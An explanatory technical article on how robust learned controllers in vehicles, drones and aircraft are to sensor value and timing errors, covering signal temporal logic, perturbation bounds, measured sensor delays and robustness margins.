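# Spatiotemporal robustness of learned controllers in cyber-physical and autonomous systems

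## Learned controllers and requirements about time

Spatiotemporal robustness is the extent to which a machine still meets a requirement when its signals are wrong in value, shifted in time, or both. It applies to drones, aircraft, robots and self-driving cars, whose sensors misjudge distances and deliver readings late or out of step with one another. *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) formally defines it for requirements in temporal logic, a family of notations for what must happen and when. Robustness is harder to assess for a machine with a learned controller, meaning one that engineers have trained at least partly from data instead of writing out all its rules. Such a controller is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights how it will respond to a reading that arrives a fifth of a second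 late.

### The control loop and its learned parts

Engineers call these machines cyber-physical systems. NIST's *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) defines them as systems that join computation, communication, sensing and actuation to physical equipment "to fulfill time-sensitive functions". A sensor measures something, a computer chooses an action, and an actuator such as a brake or a motor carries it out. The action changes what the sensor measures next, so the controller and the physical system form a closed loop.

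Because the controller runs in a feedback loop, an error at one step usually affects later ones. Suppose a distance sensor reads two metres too long. The car brakes a little late, so it is closer to the obstacle at the next reading than it would have been. If that reading is correct, the controller may compensate by braking harder. A recording of the sensor is not enough to determine whether the error would grow or be corrected. Timing errors can do as much harm as errors in value, and NIST's framework treats timing as a central design concern. For example, a system may need a limit on the delay between a measurement and its data becoming available.

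The computing step in a self-driving car traditionally has four stages (*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026). Perception turns raw sensor data into objects, drivable areas, positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a path for the car, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can use machine learning at any stage. In an end-to-end design, they train the whole chain towards the final driving behaviour, although Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many such systems still keep recognisable inner structure, such as a map of occupied space. They also note that a weakness of the modular chain is that the planning module may be working from a delayed summary of the sensor data.

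### Why a reward or an average does not state the requirement

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that bring a higher total numerical reward. A standard reward depends only on the current state and action, a restriction known as the Markov property, so it cannot express some requirements about time. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example: "the vehicle must come to a stop in the next 3 seconds". A speed of zero at one instant does not show whether the car stopped two seconds after the order or ten.

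The reward can favour a car that never stops over one that does. Suppose the penalty each second equals the car's speed in metres per second, and two cars receive the order to stop at second 0. The first car has speeds of 9, 6, 3, 0, 0, 0, for a total penalty of 18. The second brakes harder at the start but then creeps forward, with speeds of 9, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, for a total penalty of 15.

The designer could add a large penalty for any car still moving at second 3, but this works only if the state includes a clock that started with the order, which means the "current" state now contains some history. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this as the common technique. It notes that the time bounds in the requirement determine how much history the state must hold, and that for rich requirements the enlarged state becomes intractable. *About Time* (2025) instead attaches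 clocks to the reward itself, so that a task can include a deadline for picking up a passenger. Both methods work around a limit in the standard form of reward, which more careful design cannot always overcome. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks no Markov reward function exists.

Averages can also hide violations of a time requirement. A controller that stops the car in 2 seconds on 95 runs out of 100, and in 6 seconds on the other five, has an average stopping time of 2.2 seconds, which is comfortably inside the limit even though one run in twenty breaks it. Driving benchmarks have this problem on a larger scale. Guan and colleagues cite Fail2Drive, a benchmark on which strong driving models got sharply worse under matched changes of conditions, while the aggregate driving score hid the failures. Some other benchmark scores measure only how far a planned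 path lies from the one a human driver took in a recording. Because these tests don't run the controller in a closed loop, they are no evidence that it could recover from its own mistakes.

### Signals, predicates and formulas

An assessor instead needs a statement that is either true or false for a whole run. The run is represented as a discrete-time signal x, which assigns to each time step t a list of numbers, x(t) = (x₁(t), …, xₙ(t)), one for each sensor or state variable. Schön and Lindemann's main example is a simulated flight of an F-16 fighter jet. Its signal consists of the jet's east position, north position and altitude at every time step from 0 to 1847.

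A predicate is a condition on the values at a single step. It has the form h(x(t)) ≥ 0, where the function h maps the list of values x(t) to one number. For "altitude at least 1800 feet", h is the altitude minus 1800. For "outside the no-fly zone", h can be the signed distance to the zone's boundary, which is positive outside and negative inside.

Signal temporal logic (STL) builds longer requirements from predicates. Every predicate is a formula. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are the five combinations below, where a and b are whole numbers of steps and a ≤ b.

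| Formula | Read as | True at step t when |
|---|---|---|
| φ ∧ ψ | and | φ and ψ are both true at t |
| φ ∨ ψ | or | at least one of them is true at t |
| G[a,b] φ | always | φ is true at every step from t+a to t+b |
| F[a,b] φ | eventually | φ is true at one or more steps from t+a to t+b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | until | ψ is true at some step s from t+a to t+b, and φ is true at every step from t to s, including s |

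The interval counts from the step at which the formula is evaluated, so F[0,10] means "within ten steps from now". A signal satisfies a requirement when the formula is true at step 0. Schön and Lindemann leave "not" out of their grammar because it can always be pushed inwards until it meets a predicate, where it only reverses the inequality. "If φ then ψ", written φ → ψ, is short for "not φ, or ψ".

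Authors define "until" differently. In the table, φ must still hold at the moment ψ becomes true. In *ReasonSTL* (2026), a paper on translating English into STL, φ need only hold up to the step before. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, distinguish three versions, including one in which φ need not hold at the starting moment either.

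Each formula is built from smaller formulas, so it forms a tree whose leaves are predicates. *DeepSTL* (He, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that whenever an input rises above 5, an output must fall below 2 within ten time units. The formula is G(In > 5 → F[0,10](Out < 2)), where a G without an interval covers the whole signal. Its tree has five nodes, one for each subformula, including the whole formula.

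```
always
└── if … then
    ├── In > 5
    └── eventually, within 10
        └── Out < 2
```

One evaluates the formula from the leaves upwards, listing the steps at which each node is true. Suppose the deadline is shortened to two steps and "always" to steps 0 to 4, and that In is above 5 at steps 1 and 4 while Out is below 2 only at step 3. The "eventually" node is then true at steps 1, 2 and 3, because step 3 comes at most two steps after each. The "if … then" node is true at steps 0 to 3 but false at step 4, where In is above 5 and Out is not below 2 at any step from 4 to 6. This one false entry makes "always" false, and with it the whole requirement. The formula needs readings from step 0 to step 6, because the outer operator runs to step 4 and the inner one extends two steps further.

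### From English to a formula

A requirement to stay out of a zone is the easiest kind to translate into a formula. If d(t) is the F-16's signed distance from the no-fly zone, the formula for its flight is G[0,1847](d ≥ 0).

The requirement "stop within the next three seconds" uses the operator F ("eventually"). With ten readings a second, and a speed v of at most 0.1 metres per second counting as stopped, it becomes F[0,30](0.1 − v ≥ 0). A car that halts for one reading and then drives on satisfies this formula. If the car must also stay stopped for two seconds, the formula is F[0,30] G[0,20](0.1 − v ≥ 0), where G means "always". Deadlines often leave open whether a condition must hold once or keep holding. Schön and Lindemann require the jet to clear a threat corridor by step 581, which they write as "outside the corridor at every step from 581 onwards". A jet that starts outside the corridor,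 flies in and remains there would satisfy "eventually outside, within 581 steps".

An example of "hold one condition until another occurs" is a car that must keep its speed v at or below 30 km/h until its position p reaches the end of a school zone at 400 metres, which it must do within 600 steps. The formula is (30 − v ≥ 0) U[0,600] (p − 400 ≥ 0). A car that parks halfway through the zone obeys the speed limit but fails the formula, because "until" in STL, unlike in ordinary English, requires the second condition to come true in time.

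Published formulas can also misuse until. Another of the F-16 requirements is that the jet climb from below 1600 feet to above 1800 feet between steps 1349 and 1649. Schön and Lindemann's formula, evaluated at step 1349, amounts to (altitude < 1600) U[0,300] (altitude > 1800). Under their definition of until, the first condition must still hold at the step where the second becomes true. No flight can satisfy this, because the altitude would have to be below 1600 and above 1800 feet at once. Under the ReasonSTL definition, a flight can satisfy the formula only if the jet gains more than 200 feet in a single step. The English sentence doesn't restrict the altitudes in between, so a faithful translation, again evaluated at step 1349, is (altitude < 1600) ∧ F[0,300](altitude > 1800).

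Mistakes of this sort are common. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) reports tests of students and researchers on linear temporal logic, which predates STL and has no numerical time bounds. When translating English into formulas, students got 47% of their answers wrong in each of two rounds, and researchers got 28% wrong. The most common error was omitting "always", which turns a rule that must hold at all times into a condition on a single moment. Both groups did better when translating formulas into English, with students getting 23% and 24% wrong in the two rounds and researchers 15%. Judging whether a formula guarantees a goal takes more than paraphrasing it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether given STL formulas guaranteed a win in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose the right answer from three options 45% of the time on average. They did worst on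 formulas that permitted a loss, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

Some of the difficulty lies in the English requirements, before anyone translates them into logic. He et al. compared 130 STL requirements from papers and industrial documents with their English originals, and judged only 46 of the originals clear. Another 43 needed an expert to supply missing information, and 41 were ambiguous. Translations by language models still need to be checked. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, dropped an "eventually" from an aerospace requirement, so its formula left the navigation system no time to compute its answer. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tallies errors in model-written formulas, including 23 cases where the formula could be true even though the system had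 violated the requirement. These errors are the worst kind for an assessor, because every later measurement is based on the formula.

### Two cars and one verdict

A small example shows what a true-or-false verdict leaves out. Two cars drive along a straight road in the same direction. At step t, the rear car is at r(t) = 2t metres and the front car is at f(t) = 2t + 12 metres. The signal has two components, r and f, and the requirement is that the gap is always at least zero, written G(f − r ≥ 0). The gap is 12 metres at every step, so the formula is true.

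That verdict applies to only one trajectory. The positions are two fixed lists of numbers, so they do not show what the rear car's controller would have done if the front car had braked. Zhang and colleagues explicitly distinguish between evaluating an STL formula on a single trajectory and determining whether a system satisfies it. A system under a given controller strictly satisfies the formula only if every trajectory it can produce does so.

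Even for the one trajectory, "true" does not indicate how much room the cars have. The formula is true with 12 metres of room, and it is still true if the front car is at 2t + 0.1 metres, ten centimetres ahead, or at exactly 2t, with no gap at all. At 2t − 0.1 it is false. "True" also does not indicate how many steps late the rear car's position could arrive before the computed gap was wrong by one metre, or by ten.

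Fainekos and Pappas compared two oscillating signals under the rule that a value below −10 must be followed within two time units by a value above 10. Both signals satisfied the rule, one easily and the other barely. When they added a small amount of noise to the second signal, it violated the rule. They proposed replacing the true-or-false verdict with a margin, a number that measures how large a disturbance the signal can tolerate before it violates the rule.

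## Stating which sensor and timing errors are allowed

Before computing a margin, an assessor has to define the set of errors that the signal should tolerate. Schön and Lindemann do this with a formula for a signal whose values and timing may both be wrong:

x̃ᵢ(t) = xᵢ(t − δᵢ) + eᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ is component i of the nominal signal, which is recorded or simulated without these errors. The formula takes the component's value from δᵢ steps earlier and adds a value error eᵢ(t), so δᵢ = 3 means that the component is three steps late. The assessor sets the limits Δ_T and Δ_X. Every shift δᵢ must lie between −Δ_T and Δ_T, and the size of the value errors, ‖e(t)‖, must not exceed Δ_X at any step. Each δᵢ is a whole number that stays the same for the entire run, but the value errors can change in any way from step to step.

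Negative shifts make a component early. This can happen when a sensor's clock is one step behind, because a reading taken at step 8 is then labelled "step 7" and the logged signal is one step early. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers shifts in only one direction, on the grounds that delays are more common in practice. If a component can only be late, the assessor can likewise let its shift range from 0 to Δ_T.

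### Shifting components together or apart

*Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (Lindemann, Rodionova and Pappas, 2022) distinguishes synchronous shifts, which move all components by the same number of steps, from asynchronous shifts, which move each component by its own number. The difference is large in the two-car example, where the rear car is at 2t metres and the front car is at 2t + 12.

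| Shift | Rear position | Front position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2t | 2t + 12 | 12 m |
| Both one step late | 2t − 2 | 2t + 10 | 12 m |
| Front one step late | 2t | 2t + 10 | 10 m |
| Rear one step early, front one step late | 2t + 2 | 2t + 10 | 8 m |

Each car covers 2 metres per step, so the gap is 12 + 2(δ_r − δ_f) metres, where δ_r and δ_f are the shifts of the rear and front car in steps. Equal shifts leave the gap unchanged, while one-step shifts in opposite directions can reduce it by 4 metres.

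A common shift is harmless here because the requirement applies at every step and has no deadline. If the rear car had to pass a junction by step 30, a common delay of one step could make it miss the deadline. Common delays also matter when a controller acts on the late readings.

The effect of a time shift also depends on the choice of signal. If the rear car measures the gap directly with radar, the signal has a single component that equals 12 at every step, so no time shift can change it.

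Signal components that come from one sensor or share a clock should usually shift in time by the same amount. Lindemann and colleagues note that a vehicle's position and velocity are often subject to the same timing uncertainty. Grouping such components rules out combinations that cannot occur, such as a satellite receiver delivering a jet's north position on time and its east position late. Grouping also reduces computation. If shifts can be up to 10 steps either way, each independent shift has 21 possible values. Three cars with two components each then have 21⁶, or about 86 million, combinations if every component shifts separately, but only 21³ = 9,261 if each car's components shift together.

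### Measuring the size of a value error

The norm ‖e(t)‖ combines the list of errors at one step into a single size. Schön and Lindemann allow any norm across the components, but always take the largest size over time. A signal with one bad reading therefore has the same overall error as a signal whose readings are all as bad as that one.

Suppose the norm of the two cars' position errors is limited to 1 metre. Under the maximum norm, which takes the largest component, both positions can be wrong by a metre at once, so the gap between the cars can be wrong by 2 metres. Under the Euclidean norm, the squares of the two errors must add up to at most 1, so the gap can be wrong by at most √2 metres, about 1.41. The maximum norm suits separate sensors, each with its own rated error, while the Euclidean norm suits a single position measurement that can be off by some distance in any direction.

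The norm also determines whether the order of the value and timing errors matters. Suppose the value errors come first, and are (1, 0) at one step and (0, 1) at the next. An asynchronous shift can then bring both 1s into the same step, where the combined error has size 1.41 under the Euclidean norm but still 1 under the maximum norm. Schön and Lindemann shift the signal first and add the value errors afterwards, which keeps the value error at each step within the limit under either norm.

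Signal components with different units need scaling. For example, a signal may combine a position with a rated error of 2 metres and a speed with a rated error of 0.1 metres per second. An unscaled limit of 2 would let the speed be wrong by twenty times its rating. Dividing each error by its sensor's rated error solves this. A limit of Δ_X = 1 then keeps every sensor within its rating, and Δ_X = 1.5 allows 50% more. The result is still a norm, so the formula covers it. Timing limits may also need to differ between components, for instance if a camera can be three steps late but a wheel sensor only one. The formula for the perturbed signal allows this, although Schön and Lindemann's definition uses the same Δ_T for all components.

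### Jitter, stretched time and missing samples

Real delays often change from one reading to the next, which engineers call jitter. The formula does not cover jitter, because δᵢ is constant. This makes no difference for a requirement such as "the gap is always at least zero", which tests each step separately. If jitter causes a violation at some step, constant shifts equal to the delays at that step would cause it too.

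An "eventually" requirement, by contrast, can hold when the whole signal is late but fail when a single reading is late. Suppose a drone must be over its landing pad at some step from 0 to 10, and is there only at step 5. If the whole signal is one step late, the visit appears at step 6 and the requirement still holds. If only the reading for step 5 is late, it repeats the position from step 4. The reading for step 6 is on time, but the drone has left by then, so the visit never appears in the signal.

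The assessor can cover jitter by treating it as a value error. *Boxi* (2025), a paper on sensor design for robots, approximates the position error as e = v · Δt, the speed multiplied by the timing error. Similarly, if a robot turns at 200 degrees per second, a timestamp error of 1 millisecond rotates its measurements by 0.2 degrees. In a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, this displaces a point 25 metres away by about 8.7 centimetres. In the two-car example, a delay that varies between zero and one step becomes a value error of up to 2 metres. The conversion is safe but pessimistic, because it also allows errors that no delay could produce, such as a car appearing 2 metres ahead of its true position.

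A clock that runs at the wrong rate stretches or compresses time. A clock that is 0.1% fast is one step off after 1,000 steps and ten off after 10,000, so no single δᵢ describes the error. Neither Lindemann and colleagues nor Schön and Lindemann include stretching in their definitions, although the Skorokhod metric, another way of comparing signals, allows for it.

The formula also gives every component a value at every step, so it cannot represent a missing value. The effect of a dropped sample depends on how the software fills the gap. If it reuses the last reading, the delay grows by one step for each consecutive sample lost, as it does during jitter. Drops can be frequent. When *ADPerf* (2025) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation, obstacle detection took 128.1 milliseconds on average, and the system dropped 6.8% of lidar frames because it could not keep up.

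Shifting a recording leaves missing values at its ends. For example, a late component needs values from before the recording starts. Lindemann and colleagues fill these in by repeating the first or last value, which can hide an error. If the front car is one step late, the distance between the cars at step 0 should be 10 metres, but repeating the front car's first position makes it 12. Schön and Lindemann instead start their F-16 recording 50 steps before the part of the flight they assess.

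When the formula does not fit, the assessor can define the errors as simulator settings. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes the allowed deviations as a set of parameter values around a nominal one. These parameters can represent a vehicle's mass or a sensor's error, and a drop rate or a range of jitter could also be a parameter.

### Where the bounds come from

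A sensor's data sheet gives a first estimate of its value errors, but the rated accuracy is not necessarily the maximum error. If the rating is a standard deviation and the errors are normally distributed, about one reading in three is off by more than the rating, and about one in 370 is off by more than three times the rating.

Timing bounds require measurements on the machine itself, which can come from the log of a clock-synchronisation program. For *The Rosario Dataset v2* (2025), a collection of recordings from an agricultural robot, researchers logged the offset between the robot's clock and satellite time. Most outliers came from the first 30 seconds, before synchronisation had settled. An assessor can leave these early outliers out of the timing bound only if the robot waits that long before it starts work.

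Timestamps can be wrong even with a perfect clock, because software may add them well after the sensor took the reading. This was a concern with one of the cameras used for *FoMo* (2026), a set of robot recordings from a forest. To estimate the delay, the researchers filmed a stream of barcodes that each encoded the current time, and compared the encoded time in each image with the image's timestamp.

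Another method is to look for movements that two sensors both recorded. *Development and Validation of an Integrated LiDAR-Camera System for Real-Time Monitoring* (2026) applied it to the unsynchronised lidar and camera clocks of a system for underground mines. The estimated offset was about 32 milliseconds, and less than 3 milliseconds remained after correction. At ten steps per second, 32 milliseconds is about a third of a step, which the assessor would have to round up to a full step.

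A single offset per sensor is only approximate for a spinning lidar, which captures different parts of a frame at different times. *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset from vehicles that share sensor data, compared ways of matching lidar to camera images. Matching each object by the average capture time of its lidar points, instead of matching whole frames by timestamp, raised the average overlap between bounding boxes from 0.37 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect.

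The delay between sensing and deciding can be much longer than any of these clock errors. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports an average delay of 522 milliseconds on a full-size autonomous vehicle running Autoware, including 369 milliseconds spent passing messages between programs. The shortest delay was 320 milliseconds and the longest 1,418, and one in a hundred exceeded 1,037. At 64 km/h, a car travels about 9 metres in the average delay and 25 metres in the longest. At ten steps per second, the measured range is equivalent to a constant delay of about three steps plus jitter of up to eleven more. The full delay was longer, because these figures exclude the time the sensors took to capture the data and the time the vehicle took to act on the decision.

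A long delay doesn't have to cause a large error if the timestamps are accurate. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) reports an average delay of about 250 milliseconds between camera exposure and detection on a small boat that collects floating waste. The boat had fast, accurate satellite positioning, so its software could work out where the boat had been when the camera took the picture. This removed most of the delay's effect on control.

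The assessor must also decide how rare a delay the bound should cover. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a speed benchmark for computers in cars, scores safety-critical tasks by their 99.9% latency, the delay that only one result in a thousand exceeds. This level is a compromise, because estimating rarer delays requires more samples and longer runs. If a sensor delivers ten readings a second, delays still exceed a bound set at this level about once every 100 seconds.

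### Learned perception with misaligned inputs

Offsets of a tenth of a second can badly disrupt neural networks that combine data from several sensors. *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (Fan, Zuo and colleagues at the robotaxi company Zoox, 2025) examines a 30-minute log from a vehicle in a busy area, where camera or lidar data was sometimes one frame, or 100 milliseconds, out of date. The paper then tests a detector on recordings in which the camera was always 100 milliseconds late, using F1, a percentage score that falls with both missed objects and false alarms.

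| Test | Pedestrians | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronised data | 28.2% | 52.8% |
| Camera 100 ms late | 6.3% | 36.6% |
| No camera data | 30.1% | 52.9% |
| Camera 100 ms late, detector trained with some late data | 26.8% | 52.1% |

Late camera data gave much worse results than no camera data. Training with added late data, equal to only 1.25% of the original data, fixed most of the problem and barely changed the scores on synchronised data.

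Some of the accuracy lost to delayed sensor data comes from the vehicle's own movement, which software can correct. In *AsyncBEV*, Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. Because nuScenes leaves out badly synchronised scenes, they created the misalignment by substituting older lidar data. With lidar data half a second old, one detector's score on moving objects fell from 47.5 to 26.1 out of 100. Correcting for the car's own motion raised the score on stationary objects from 44.2 to 67.5, close to the synchronised level of 69.0, but raised the score on moving objects only to 26.8. Adding a learned component that estimates how other objects have moved raised the moving-object score to 43.4.

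Delaying all sensors by the same amount harms some tasks much more than others. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) tests delayed inputs on a detector and on a separate network that tracks cars from frame to frame. Delaying both of the tracker's sensors by the same five frames lowered its accuracy by only 1.4%, whereas random delays lowered it by 60.5%. The detector's score for cars was 88.8 out of 100 with synchronised data, 30.5 with the lidar one frame late, and 9.6 with both sensors one frame late. A camera delay alone lowered the score by only 7.4%, in contrast to the Zoox detector, so a timing limit that suits one network may not suit another.

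All these scores come from recordings, so we cannot conclude from them whether a vehicle would have met its requirements. They do affect where in the system the assessor should state the errors. If the signal consists of object positions from a learned detector, a 100-millisecond delay at the detector's input can do more than shift the signal by 100 milliseconds. The detector may put an object in the wrong place, which a value error can represent, or miss it entirely, in which case the formula does not apply.

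### Mistakes in setting the bounds

Bounds that are too narrow make a system look more reliable than it is. Bounds end up too narrow when someone uses the average latency as the limit, or measures the delay from a timestamp recorded after the sensor took the reading. Assuming that performance will be similar just beyond the tested range is also risky. In *MSC-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran six camera-lidar detectors on data in which frames froze at random. Performance was stable when the probability of freezing was 20% or 40% but dropped dramatically at 60%, which tests that stopped at 40% would have missed.

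Another mistake is to treat errors as independent when they tend to occur together. In the same benchmark, lost camera frames and incomplete lidar readings each had little effect alone but did substantial damage in combination. The formula includes every combination within its limits, but an assessor can still miss the dangerous ones by testing one sensor at a time or by multiplying the sensors' separate error probabilities. If the camera and the lidar are each late in 1% of readings, both will be late together once in 10,000 readings if the delays are independent, but once in 100 if an overloaded computer always delays both.

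Bounds can also be wider than the errors of any real sensor. Almost any controller fails if the errors are large enough, so Zhang and colleagues look for small deviations that cause a violation, which are more likely to occur in practice. An assessor who sets the bounds too wide may reject a good controller or make engineers guard against errors that never happen. Wang and colleagues test a half-second offset, which they call a worst case that may be uncommon. It is five times the offset Fan and colleagues found in their log, so failing that test would not show that a detector is unsafe on Zoox's vehicles. But 30 minutes of driving is too little to rule out a half-second offset, so an assessor who chooses a bound of 100 milliseconds should keep checking it against logs from vehicles in service.

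## Measuring tolerance to value errors and timing errors separately

Once the limits Δ_X and Δ_T are set, the assessor needs to know whether a trajectory would still meet the requirement under every error within them. The simplest approach treats value and timing errors separately. Spatial robustness is the largest value error under which the requirement still holds when the timing is exact. Temporal robustness is the largest time shift under which it still holds when the values are exact. The assessor compares spatial robustness with Δ_X and temporal robustness with Δ_T.

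### Distance to the nearest violating signal

Fainekos and Pappas define robustness to value errors using the distance between two signals, which is the largest difference between their values at any step. The robustness of a signal that satisfies the requirement is its distance to the nearest signal that violates it. If that distance is 4 metres, every signal less than 4 metres from the original also satisfies the requirement. A signal that violates the requirement gets a negative value, whose size is its distance to the nearest satisfying signal.

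In the two-car example, the gap is always 12 metres, and a signal violates the requirement only if it puts the rear car ahead of the front car at some step. Under the maximum norm, the smallest errors that do this shift each car's position towards the other by just over 6 metres, so the spatial robustness is 6 metres per position sensor. Errors of exactly 6 metres reduce the gap to zero, which the requirement allows. If only one sensor is wrong, it can be off by up to 12 metres. Under the Euclidean norm, two 6-metre errors have a combined size of 6√2, so the robustness is about 8.5 metres.

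Searching directly for the nearest violating signal is rarely practical. For a finite recording, Fainekos and Pappas describe a method that lists every possible pattern of true and false predicates over all the steps, keeps the patterns that satisfy the formula, and works out which signal values produce them. Two predicates over 20 steps already have 2⁴⁰ patterns, about a trillion. Fainekos and Pappas therefore also give rules that compute a margin quickly but sometimes underestimate the true distance.

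### Building the margin from the predicates

Like the true-or-false evaluation, the rules work up the formula's tree from the leaves, but they give each node a number at each time step. At a leaf, this number is the signed distance from the signal's current value to the boundary of the region where the predicate is true, positive inside the region and negative outside.

| Formula | Margin at step t |
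|---|---|
| not φ | the margin of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two margins |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest margin of φ from step t+a to t+b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest margin of φ from step t+a to t+b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the largest result over all steps s from t+a to t+b, where the result for s is the smaller of ψ's margin at s and φ's smallest margin from t to s |

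Suppose a drone must stay outside a no-fly zone from step 0 to step 4, and its distances from the zone are 9, 6, 4, 5 and 8 metres. The "always" formula takes the smallest distance, so the margin is 4 metres. At step 2, a position error of slightly more than 4 metres towards the zone would put the drone inside it.

Now suppose the drone must be over a landing pad at some step from 0 to 10. It is over the pad from step 4 to step 8, at distances of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 metres from the nearest edge, and away from the pad at all other steps. The "eventually" operator takes the largest value, 3 metres. Errors would have to move the drone off the pad at all five steps to violate this requirement, and the largest error needed would be at step 6.

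The guarantee also holds for the computed margin. A value error of size ε changes the signed distance at each leaf by at most ε. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026), which studies how errors in a random process affect such margins, proves that if no input to a minimum or maximum changes by more than ε, the result doesn't either. The margin of the whole formula therefore changes by at most ε. If it started above ε, it stays positive, which means the formula is still true. A margin of exactly zero doesn't show whether the formula is true, because the signal is then on a boundary that may or may not belong to the permitted region.

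This argument holds only if the leaves are distances. Many authors instead use the predicate function h itself, as *Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization* (2026) does for robots. For the two cars, h is the gap, so the rules return 12 metres, twice the position-sensor error that can be tolerated. We can correct this by dividing by a constant L such that an error of size ε changes h by at most Lε. Here L is 2 under the maximum norm, because a 1-metre error in each position can change the gap by 2 metres. The corrected tolerance is therefore 12/2 = 6 metres.

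### Where the rules underestimate

Fainekos and Pappas give an example that can be pictured as a robot in a corridor. The robot stands at position 0 and must always be in range of at least one of two beacons. The first covers positions from −1 to 2 metres and the second from −2 to 1. Together they cover −2 to 2, so the robot's position can be wrong by up to 2 metres. But the robot is only 1 metre from the nearest end of each beacon's range. The rules take the larger of these two distances, so they return 1 metre, half the true distance.

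The rules can return a margin of zero even when no error could violate the formula. If one beacon covers every position from 0 upwards and the other every position from 0 downwards, the robot is always in range, but at 0 it is on the boundary of both ranges, so the rules return zero. An assessor who sees a small margin for a formula with "or", "eventually" or "until" should therefore check whether a small error could actually violate it. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the margin equals the true distance for a satisfied formula built only from predicates, negated predicates, "and" and "always". Many safety requirements, such as keeping a gap or avoiding a zone, have this form.

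### Counting steps at each predicate

The first definition of temporal robustness used the same minimum and maximum rules. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) attributes it to Donzé and Maler (2010) and analyses a slightly modified version. At each leaf, a count of steps replaces the distance. If a predicate is true at step t, its tolerance to the signal being early is the number of consecutive later steps at which it stays true, because an early signal shows later values sooner. Its tolerance to the signal being late is the number of consecutive earlier steps at which it was true. The rules then combine the early and late counts separately.

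For the drone, "over the pad" is true from step 4 to step 8. At step 8 it has been true for four earlier steps, so the "eventually" formula has a tolerance of 4 steps to lateness. At step 4 it stays true for four later steps, so the tolerance to earliness is also 4 steps. The real tolerance is greater. If the whole signal is 6 steps late, the visit lasts from step 10 to step 14 and still meets the deadline, and if it is 8 steps early, the visit ends at step 0. The rules underestimate the tolerance because the maximum selects one step at which the predicate must stay true, even though another step of the visit could replace it.

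Treating the two directions separately has a more serious drawback, which Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2023) illustrate with the formula p ∨ q in *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications*. In a version with numbered steps, p is true from step 3 to step 5, q is true from step 4 to step 7, and the formula must hold at step 5. The rules return a tolerance of 2 steps in each direction. But if p is one step early and q is two steps late, both are false at step 5. They therefore count how many steps each predicate stays true in both directions at once. This gives 0 for p and 1 for q, so the formula's margin is 1, and it still holds if each predicate shifts by up to one step in either direction.

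When engineers design a plan to maximise a margin, the choice of margin affects the plan they get. In the same paper, a simulated robot has to reach one zone between steps 10 and 14 and another between steps 19 and 23. The plan that maximised tolerance to earliness could tolerate being 10 steps early but no lateness. The plan that maximised the combined margin could tolerate 4 steps in either direction, but took 12.4 seconds to compute instead of 3.0.

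### Shifting the signal under the whole formula

Lindemann and colleagues define temporal robustness by shifting the signal, evaluating the whole formula on the shifted copy, and comparing the verdict with the original one, rather than by working through the predicates. Synchronous temporal robustness is the largest τ for which shifting all components by the same amount, anywhere from −τ to τ, never changes the verdict. Asynchronous temporal robustness is the largest τ for which shifting each component by its own amount within that range never changes the verdict. Both values are negative if the original signal violates the formula. The drone's synchronous robustness is 6 steps, the smaller of its tolerances to lateness and earliness.

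These definitions guarantee that no component shifts within the asynchronous margin can change the verdict. Lindemann and colleagues point out that the 2010 definition lacks this guarantee because it shifts the truth values of each predicate in time, not the underlying signal. In the two-car example, the predicate "the gap is at least zero" is true at every step, so shifting its truth values never produces a "false", and its count of steps is infinite. But shifting one car and not the other produces gaps that never occurred in the original signal, some of them negative.

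With time shifts of δ_r for the rear car and δ_f for the front car, the gap is 12 + 2(δ_r − δ_f) metres. If each shift is limited to Δ_T steps, the gap is smallest when the rear car is Δ_T steps early and the front car is Δ_T steps late, which gives 12 − 4Δ_T metres. At 3 steps this gap is zero and the requirement still holds, but at 4 steps it is −4 metres, which violates the requirement. The asynchronous robustness is therefore 3 steps, while the synchronous robustness is unlimited because equal shifts cancel. If the positions can only be late, the smallest gap is 12 − 2Δ_T metres, and the cars can tolerate shifts of up to 6 steps.

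The 2022 paper by Rodionova and colleagues proves that the step-counting method does guarantee tolerance to separate component shifts if every predicate depends only on components that shift together. Their example is three drones, each with an altitude and a velocity that share a delay. If each predicate concerns a single drone, delaying a drone only delays its predicates, so the step count is a safe bound. A predicate about the distance between two drones would break this condition, as the gap between the cars does.

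In the 2022 paper, "asynchronous" means that each predicate has its own shift, whereas Lindemann and colleagues use the word to mean that each component of the signal has its own shift. An asynchronous robustness of 5 steps in a paper or a tool's output could refer to either, so readers need to know which definition applies before comparing it with sensor delays.

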